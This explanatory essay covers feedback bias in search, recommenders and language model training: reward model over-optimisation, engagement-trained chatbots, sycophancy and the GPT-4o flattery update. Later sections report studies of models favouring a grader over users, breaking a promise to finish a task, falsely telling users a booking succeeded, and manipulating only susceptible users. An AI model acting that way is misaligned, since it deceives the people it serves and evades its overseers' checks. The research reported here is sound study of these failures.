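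Raters could do the same when their scores and choices conflict, or when they judge two wordings of one request differently. This won't always work. Kahneman also showed people that they had made opposite choices about a disease, depending on whether the question was worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. They were dumbfounded and didn't feel that either answer was the real one. A reward model trained on answers to either version would still assign scores to the options.

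## What goes wrong when a system chooses the data it learns from?

People can judge only what they see, and software usually determines what they see. A search engine ranks the pages, a recommender selects the films on the home screen, and a language model in training writes the answers that raters compare. Each system then learns from judgements that depend partly on its own earlier output.

### Clicks follow position

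Joachims argued in 2002 that a click shows only that a link looked better than the ones the user skipped. He and his colleagues then tracked people's eyes to see how they read a page of results. *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) concluded that clicks are informative but biased. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gave a longer account.

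Students at Cornell University used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. The first result might have been better, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students and asked separate judges which descriptions looked more promising. When the more promising result was first, students clicked only on it in 15 searches and only on the second result in 1. When the more promising result was second, they clicked only on it in 7 searches and only on the less promising result above it in 10.

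Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, because the students seemed to trust Google's ranking over their own reading. This part of the study had usable eye tracking for only 16 students, but the effect was large.

Comparing clicked links with skipped ones avoids some of this bias. These comparisons agreed with the judges 81% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 90% of the time. But the comparisons have their own bias, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) explain in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. They arise only when a user skips a result and clicks one below it, so they always favor the lower-ranked result. A program that learns only from these comparisons therefore tends to reverse the ranking.

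Raters may also favour whichever chatbot answer comes first, a problem that alignment researchers have partly repaired by randomising the order.

### Ratings that people choose to give

Most people rate only a few of the songs or films they come across. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first published in 2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues tested whether those few are typical. They asked 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service how often they rated songs, depending on how much they liked them.

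| Opinion of the song | Share who say they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Love | 94% |
| Like | 73% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Hate | 78% |

Each user then rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer for these songs than for songs the same users had chosen to rate. When someone had rated the same song both ways, the two scores largely agreed, so users hadn't become harsher. The more likely reason is that users could steer the radio service towards music they liked, so they mostly heard, and rated, songs that suited them.

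A recommender trained on a selection of ratings that skews favourable will overestimate how much people like everything else. The usual test on held-out ratings won't reveal this error, because those ratings come from the same selection.

Paid raters have less opportunity to choose what they rate, because they judge whatever pair they are given, much as the radio users rated the random songs. But when developers train on upvotes or on ratings that chatbot users volunteer, the users choose which answers to rate, and an answer that leaves them indifferent may get no rating. Developers seem to neglect this problem, although they could repeat the radio experiment by asking a random sample of users to rate a random sample of answers.

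### Recommenders trained on their own recommendations

Recommenders also retrain regularly on what people watched or bought, which depends on what earlier versions recommended. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), using 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item, favouring those they expected to enjoy and those near the top of their list. Some recommenders trained once, and others retrained in each of 90 rounds.

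To measure how alike people's choices became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared the result with that of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

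In the simulation, training the recommender once made users' choices slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect soon faded. With repeated training, the excess similarity kept growing without making users better off. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had converged most with their neighbour's. A simulation can't show how strong the effect is on a real platform, but it shows that choices can become more alike even if nobody's tastes change.

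The feedback loop also distorts comparisons between recommenders. Chaney and colleagues warn that a test on data collected by one system favours other systems that work in a similar way.

### Weighting by the chance of being seen

Joachims and colleagues proposed a correction in 2016. Suppose a search engine displays the same two results 100 times. The first gets 30 clicks and the second gets 20, but users look at the second only half the time. (This is an illustration. In the eye-tracking study, people looked at the top two results about equally, and attention dropped faster further down.) Of the 50 people who looked at the second result, 20 clicked on it, so it would have had about 40 clicks if everyone had looked. The correction is

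corrected clicks = clicks / chance that a user looks at that position

This gives 30/1 = 30 for the first result and 20/0.5 = 40 for the second, so the second should move up. In general, if a result appeals to a share r of users and is shown N times in a position they look at with probability p, it gets N × p × r clicks on average. Dividing by p leaves N × r, which does not depend on the position.

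Statisticians call p the propensity and use the same weighting in medical studies, where doctors don't choose treatments at random. A search engine can estimate p with a small experiment that randomly moves results to the top. If the same results get 40 clicks in first place and 20 in second, the second position has half the propensity of the first.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied this to ratings. They filled in every rating in a film dataset, then revealed 5% of them, with high ratings more likely to appear, as in real data. One set of predictions mistook some 1-star films for 5-star films, and another mistook the same number of 4-star films for 5-star films.

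| Predictions | True average error | Error in the revealed ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some 1-star films predicted as 5 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some 4-star films predicted as 5 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The worse predictions score better on the ordinary test because people rarely rate the films that those predictions get wrong. Weighting recovers the true errors almost exactly, but the researchers knew the propensities in this experiment. Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting in their simulated loop, and in a preliminary test it made users better off and their choices less alike.

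The method fails if an item has no chance of being seen, because there are no clicks to weight. It is also unreliable when the chance is very small. Suppose 40% of users would like a result, but it sits so far down that they look at it once in 100 displays. In 100 displays it will get no clicks about two times in three, and if it gets one, that click counts as 100. The estimated share of users who like the result will therefore usually be 0% or 100%, even though it averages 40% over many repetitions.

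The propensities also have to be correct. According to *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), estimating them is manageable for simple cases such as position bias but remains an open problem when users choose what to rate.

Trust bias is even harder to correct, because it adds clicks on irrelevant results. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that no choice of weights can correct for it in general. Suppose everyone looks at the top result, and it is clicked by everyone who finds it relevant and a fifth of those who don't. A page that is relevant to 25 people in 100 then gets 25 + 15 = 40 clicks, and a page relevant to 50 gets 50 + 10 = 60. Recovering the true numbers would take a weight of 0.63 for the first page and 0.83 for the second, so no single weight for the top position works. Vardasbi and colleagues subtract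 before dividing. Subtracting 20 from each count and dividing by 0.8 gives the correct numbers, 25 and 50.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote. Training then moves the language model towards the answers that score highest, including kinds that raters have hardly seen. The reward model is therefore least reliable on the answers that training favours most. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence of this from Anthropic's 2022 assistant, whose reward model predicted human choices less well among answers it scored highly.

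Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with its preferences and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the scores the large one gave the results. They used reinforcement learning in some runs and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, in others.

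The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. If K is the usual distance from the starting model and d is its square root, the large model's score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model overtake them. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it does so at 2.72 times the peak distance. The next table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n.

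| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score were the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, so the true score would rise more slowly but not fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better among those that raters saw, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, even when extra length no longer helps.

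Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The experiment treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out any further error from a gap between what human raters click on and what they want.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true score. Correcting for length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

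### How far can a given amount of data take a model?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified setting the true gain can be at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root and the logarithm come from a basic fact about chance. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, so each further gain requires many more draws.

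If p is 1, the second term is 7.6 with 1,000 comparisons. Letting the model drift beyond K = 7.6 then can't raise the ceiling, and it gives the model more room to exploit errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%. In tests that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, and up to 300,000 comparisons, this kind of formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

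The good fit is a little surprising, because the proof assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are built to generalise between answers. The proof also assumes that nobody uses information about which answers are good when choosing the pairs to compare, so its limit doesn't apply to developers who collect new comparisons as the model improves.

### Rewards that cannot train a new agent

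McKinney and colleagues looked for the same weakness in simulated robots. They trained an agent and a reward model together, as in the 2017 system, and a program answered the comparison questions. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. If the reward model had learned the task, the new agent should have done about as well as the first.

The new agent often did much worse than the original. In one test with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, researchers varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of questions while keeping the number of questions the same. When the original agent practised more, it performed better, but the new agent performed worse. A skilled agent produces clips of skilled running, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the clumsy movements that a beginner has to get past. The new agent still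 needed guidance on those movements.

A developer who checked only the original agent would have seen nothing wrong. The effect resembles the recommender loop, in which a system that succeeds at finding what people like collects little data about anything else. Neither Gao and colleagues nor McKinney and colleagues discuss recommender systems in their reviews of earlier work, so they rediscovered this lesson.

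### Comparing the remedies

Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause most directly, because raters see the kinds of answers the model has recently learned to write. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that training could fail when people judged only early clips. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of new comparisons by assuming that α and β stay the same after each update and that distances add up. Under those assumptions, splitting training into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final score. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, reinforcement learning to d = 4 gains 2.6 points with one reward model and 4.0 with four. These figures come from the formula rather than an experiment, and the formula can't hold for ever-smaller stages. Developers who train on a fixed dataset avoid paying for new comparisons but knowingly leave the problem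 unsolved.

Limiting drift requires no new data. But Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty prevented some of the decline but didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A limit on drift restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

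Ensembles address errors that differ from one reward model to the next. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a toy world of two rooms, where the agent was supposed to stay in one. When they used a single reward model, some new agents earned almost no true reward, because the model had accidentally given high scores to places the first agent never visited. When they averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent.

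Averaging the scores of several reward models won't always be enough, because one high score can outweigh the others. Suppose three reward models each give an ordinary answer 3 points, and give a strange one 9, 1 and 2. The strange answer wins 4 to 3 on the average, but loses 1 to 3 if the developer uses the lowest score. Using the lowest score also fails when every model has learned the same mistake, such as a preference for longer answers, from the same raters.

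Propensity weighting has reached language models too, by way of econometrics. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate from existing comparisons how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to the old policy's. Each recorded choice gets the weight

probability that the new policy writes the answer / probability that the old policy wrote it

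If the old policy wrote an answer 10% of the time and the new one would write it 40% of the time, the weight is 4. The method predicts each choice with a preference model, then applies the weights only to the prediction errors. The estimate is right in the long run if either the preference model or the old policy's probabilities are correct, so the method is called doubly robust. Xu and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods.

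This repair is limited. It reweights choices to evaluate and train the policy, but the standard reward model loss still weights every comparison equally. The method also has the weakness that the search engine researchers identified. If an answer has 100 word fragments and a new policy makes each one 10% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is about 13,800. Xu and colleagues cap such extreme weights, which makes training more stable but adds some bias. Weighting also can't help with answers that the old policy would never have written, because they aren't in the data. It therefore works best close to the starting model, where over-optimisation is mildest. Only new comparisons can provide evidence about answers further away.

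All these remedies depend on honest judgements. Shops and review sites have to deal with fake ratings, and anyone who can add comparisons to a training set could likewise poison a reward model. Weighting could make this worse if the false judgements were about rarely seen items, because those judgements count the most.

### Learning what the grader wants

The language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments exploited errors in the reward model without knowing that it existed. The researchers warned that more capable systems might one day manipulate their reward deliberately, and that the curves from these experiments might then no longer apply. Recent models do reason about how their work will be graded.

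*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models follow their grader's preferences or their users'. Models of either kind behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful work, so the researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the two sets of preferences differed. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had learned the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

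The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model at later stages sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to every authority. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

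One test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader who rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader who rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
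|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the other model when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had improved its character.

The grader in these documents was an automated code checker, so the results don't show that training on human preferences has the same effect. The same mechanism could easily operate there, however, because predicting what raters like is also a good way to score well with a reward model. o3 is also not the only model that shows awareness of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

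The closest older parallel is the website owner who designs pages to suit a search engine's ranking formula. Search companies can respond by changing the formula, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that the equivalent here, collecting new comparisons from raters, will work. New comparisons correct a model that has found errors in its reward model by chance. But a model that correctly infers what the new raters want will earn the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims, so training does not favour the second.

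## What happens when a system is trained to win its users' approval or attention?

A system can also learn to please its users if it is trained on their clicks, viewing time or thumbs-up ratings. Video sites and social media companies have trained recommenders on such signals for many years, and they found that people often click on things they don't value. Some chatbot developers have trained on the same kinds of signals.

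### From clicks to surveys

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that got many clicks. This rewarded misleading titles, because a click counted the same whether the viewer left after five seconds or watched to the end. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, later wrote on the company's blog that views immediately fell by 20%.

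But people can spend an hour on videos and wish they hadn't. YouTube began asking some viewers to rate what they had watched from one to five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five. Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict how they would have answered. This model works much like a reward model, since it extends a few human judgements to cases that nobody judged, and the recommender is then tuned to favour videos with high predicted ratings.

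In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The new formula judged how meaningful interactions were largely by counting comments, reactions and shares, and it gave angry comments as much weight as kind ones. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, employees warned that the change was making discussion on the site angrier, and European political parties told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because those spread further. Facebook was still measuring engagement, whereas YouTube had started asking users for their opinions.

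### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people also preferred the tweets ranked by engagement. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement feed and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged the tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

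| Participants' judgement | Difference in engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People liked the engagement feed slightly better overall than the chronological feed, but liked its political tweets less. The chronological feed already reflects whom people choose to follow, so that choice can't explain the difference. People also said they didn't want the angry tweets, so the algorithm isn't simply finding tweets they would pick for themselves.

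Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a more one-sided feed. The researchers chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from political opponents.

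A later study used people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how researchers surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts in a user's feed that conflicted with the user's values than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people replying to posts that anger them, since the algorithm treats a reply as interest.

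### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Suppose a party guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, assuming the guest loves crisps, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this example into a model of a website that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

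In the model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the site, and its judgement defines the user's welfare. Each post has an average value v to this self, and the time spent on it would have been worth w elsewhere. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self doesn't plan. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", a post makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self has had enough.

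A visit then has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post yields a net value of v − w. In the second phase, the impulsive self keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of these wastes time worth w. Adding the phases gives

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − w)/(1 − q) − w × p/(1 − p)

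Suppose v is 2, w is 1 and q is 0.8, and the site makes users want more of its posts without making the posts any better.

| Moreishness p | Posts per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | The user stops visiting |

The site records longer and longer visits until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with a net value of zero. Visits of ten posts could also mean that the site has improved. If q rises to 0.9 and p stays at 0, visits again last ten posts, but each visit is worth 10 to the user. The site can't distinguish these cases by visit length.

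Moreish content can still benefit users if it is also more enjoyable. If raising p to 0.5 also raises v from 2 to 2.4, the net value of a visit rises from 5 to 6. Past some point, the waste grows faster than the enjoyment, and the site can't find that point from engagement alone. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of anyone's scrolling comes from moreishness rather than enjoyment. It does show that a well-meaning company can harm users by misreading their behaviour, even if advertising plays no part in its decisions.

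### Recommenders as an alignment problem

Alignment researchers knew about these problems before chatbots became popular. *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021), by Jonathan Stray, Ivan Vendrov and colleagues, treated recommenders as a case of AI alignment and reviewed how companies had changed their systems to serve values other than engagement. It recommended better measures of what users value and more use of people's informed, considered judgements. One co-author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, later worked on the proof that reward models rank answers by Borda count. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre at Berkeley, funded the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues.

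In 2022, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Hadfield-Menell studied a further danger in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender that plans ahead can get more engagement by changing what people like. Suppose a jazz enthusiast clicks on 30% of recommendations and a fan of celebrity news clicks on 60%. A system that maximises clicks over a year may get more of them by turning the jazz enthusiast into a celebrity news fan, even if it loses some clicks on the way. A system that maximises only the next click has no such incentive, though it might change people's tastes by accident.

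Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company launches it. Training would then penalise shifts outside a range considered safe, such as one based on how preferences would have changed without the recommender. In tests with simulated users, this reduced the shifts. Somebody still has to decide which changes are safe, which is hard because influence on people's tastes can also be good, as when a music teacher changes what students like.

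The evidence from real platforms doesn't support the strongest claims about manipulation. Milli and colleagues describe studies that found people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that they were looking for those channels, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers into political extremism. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months, Andrew Guess and colleagues found that changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents.

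Those experiments changed only some users' feeds, so they could not detect effects that work through the people who write posts, such as parties becoming more negative after 2018. The audit measured users' feelings right after they read each tweet, and those feelings may fade. It seems fair to conclude that engagement ranking changes what people see, but that nobody has shown it changes their beliefs much within a few months.

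### Chatbots that people keep talking to

Chai Research runs an app for chatting with invented characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues at the company optimized a chatbot for engagement. They trained a reward model on signals such as whether the user continued the conversation after a reply, then used it to pick each reply from several candidates. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%.

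Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the longer conversations could reflect either impulse or what users value on reflection. The return rate is better evidence, because the reflective self decides whether to visit, but it indicates only that a visit is worth more than nothing. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether people were glad of the time they spent. They openly kept the assumption that engagement stands for value, since they wanted to build an entertaining chatbot.

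At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the hearts that users can attach to a chatbot's replies as a training signal. They say their approach "draws inspiration from the long history" of learning from implicit signals in recommendation systems, and cite work from YouTube and Facebook. The link to recommenders is much clearer here than in the 2017 system. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart went with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

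Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues labelled each reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, then built a set of a million examples, raising the share of hearts to 10%. The label 0 covers replies that people disliked, found useful, or never thought of reacting to. Hu and colleagues had handled the same ambiguity in television records by giving the zeros little weight.

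The reward model trained on these labels predicted user behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, so Han and colleagues combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

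| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, and in one case said it repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Replies also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship.

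The 28% increase, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128, came with a noticeable loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues considered the version with the smaller weight a healthier balance. They say they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction, so they too knowingly kept an imperfect measure, though they limited its influence.

### Raters' taste for agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can arise without feedback from the public. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for its source in comparisons that paid raters made for the company's 2022 assistant. They had a language model describe 15,000 pairs of answers by features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used logistic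 regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices.

This amounts to a conjoint analysis of the raters, with weights that play the role of part-worths. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, raising an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. Raters also valued truthfulness, so the data rewarded both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict whenever the user is wrong.

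Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model still preferred the answer that agreed with the user about 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Selecting answers with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The language model was already sycophantic before it was trained with the reward model, so raters' preferences are only part of the cause.

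Sharma and colleagues had rediscovered a form of what survey researchers call acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with statements put to them. In this case the bias began with the raters, whose wish to hear agreement shaped the model's answers.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

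OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

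OpenAI published no weights, but an invented example shows how a useful signal can change which answer scores higher overall. Suppose a frank answer scores 4 on the primary signal and 3 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 2 and 9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Neither answer has changed, and the primary signal still scores the frank one higher. The flattering answer gets the higher total because the new signal has a wide range and enough weight to outweigh that difference. Developers who add two signals together have to decide how many points on one equal a point on the other.

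OpenAI failed to notice the problem before launch. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but a trial that measures approval can't detect a fault that makes users like the model more. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

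Neither account mentions YouTube, Facebook or any research on recommenders. OpenAI publicly rediscovered that short-term approval is a poor guide to value, a lesson that had been available for years. The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 it said that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by the time people spend on it and that it had changed how it uses feedback. It has not published enough about its training for outsiders to check how much these promises changed the reward.

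### Finding the users who can be manipulated

An update that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues studied behavior that is harder to notice. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who asked for emotional support, help with bookings, or advice on harmful habits. The models learned to behave badly when it raised their ratings. For example, some told users a booking had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error.

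In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with the others. An example with invented ratings shows why training would produce this. Suppose most users give a thumbs-up to 80% of honest answers and 20% of manipulative ones, while the susceptible 2% give it to 50% of honest answers and 90% of manipulative ones. The model then gets the most approval by manipulating the susceptible users and answering everyone else honestly.

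| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 79.4% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulative only with the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

Manipulating every user would sharply lower the model's average rating, but manipulating only the few who respond with higher ratings raises it. The increase is less than one percentage point, so a company that tracked only the average would think the chatbot had improved slightly.

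Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training and having another language model veto harmful answers. These defences sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation that the veto missed. Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect the problem because they don't imitate the users the model had learned to target.

All the users were simulated, so the study shows what the training signal rewards but not how often real users would respond this way. It is also one of the few cases of a lesson from recommenders demonstrably reaching language models, because Carroll and Dragan had worked on both. None of the chatbot training methods described here uses the remedy they proposed in 2022, a penalty on changes in users' preferences. Developers still largely neglect to measure how a chatbot changes its users.

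### Do people want to be agreed with?

Experiments published in 2026 tested real people's reactions. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), reports on one that Braeden Hall and William Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of 438 participants discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that affirmed their views, a chatbot that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with no special instructions.

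People who talked to the affirming chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The popular chatbot had similar effects to the affirming one, so people were getting agreement without asking for it.

The study measured effort and how much people felt they had learned, but not whether they made better decisions. People whose views are attacked have more to reply to, and their long replies may partly be self-defence. Each person also had only one conversation on one kind of topic. But a South Korean government survey that Lee cites suggests the stakes can be high. Of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 449 had consulted it about their mental health or other personal problems, and about 18% of those said they had made a major decision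 on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

In another experiment, from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot before choosing one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and the preference held whichever chatbot people tried first. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some of this preference is reasonable, because people don't always want advice. Still, almost half chose the neutral or challenging chatbot.

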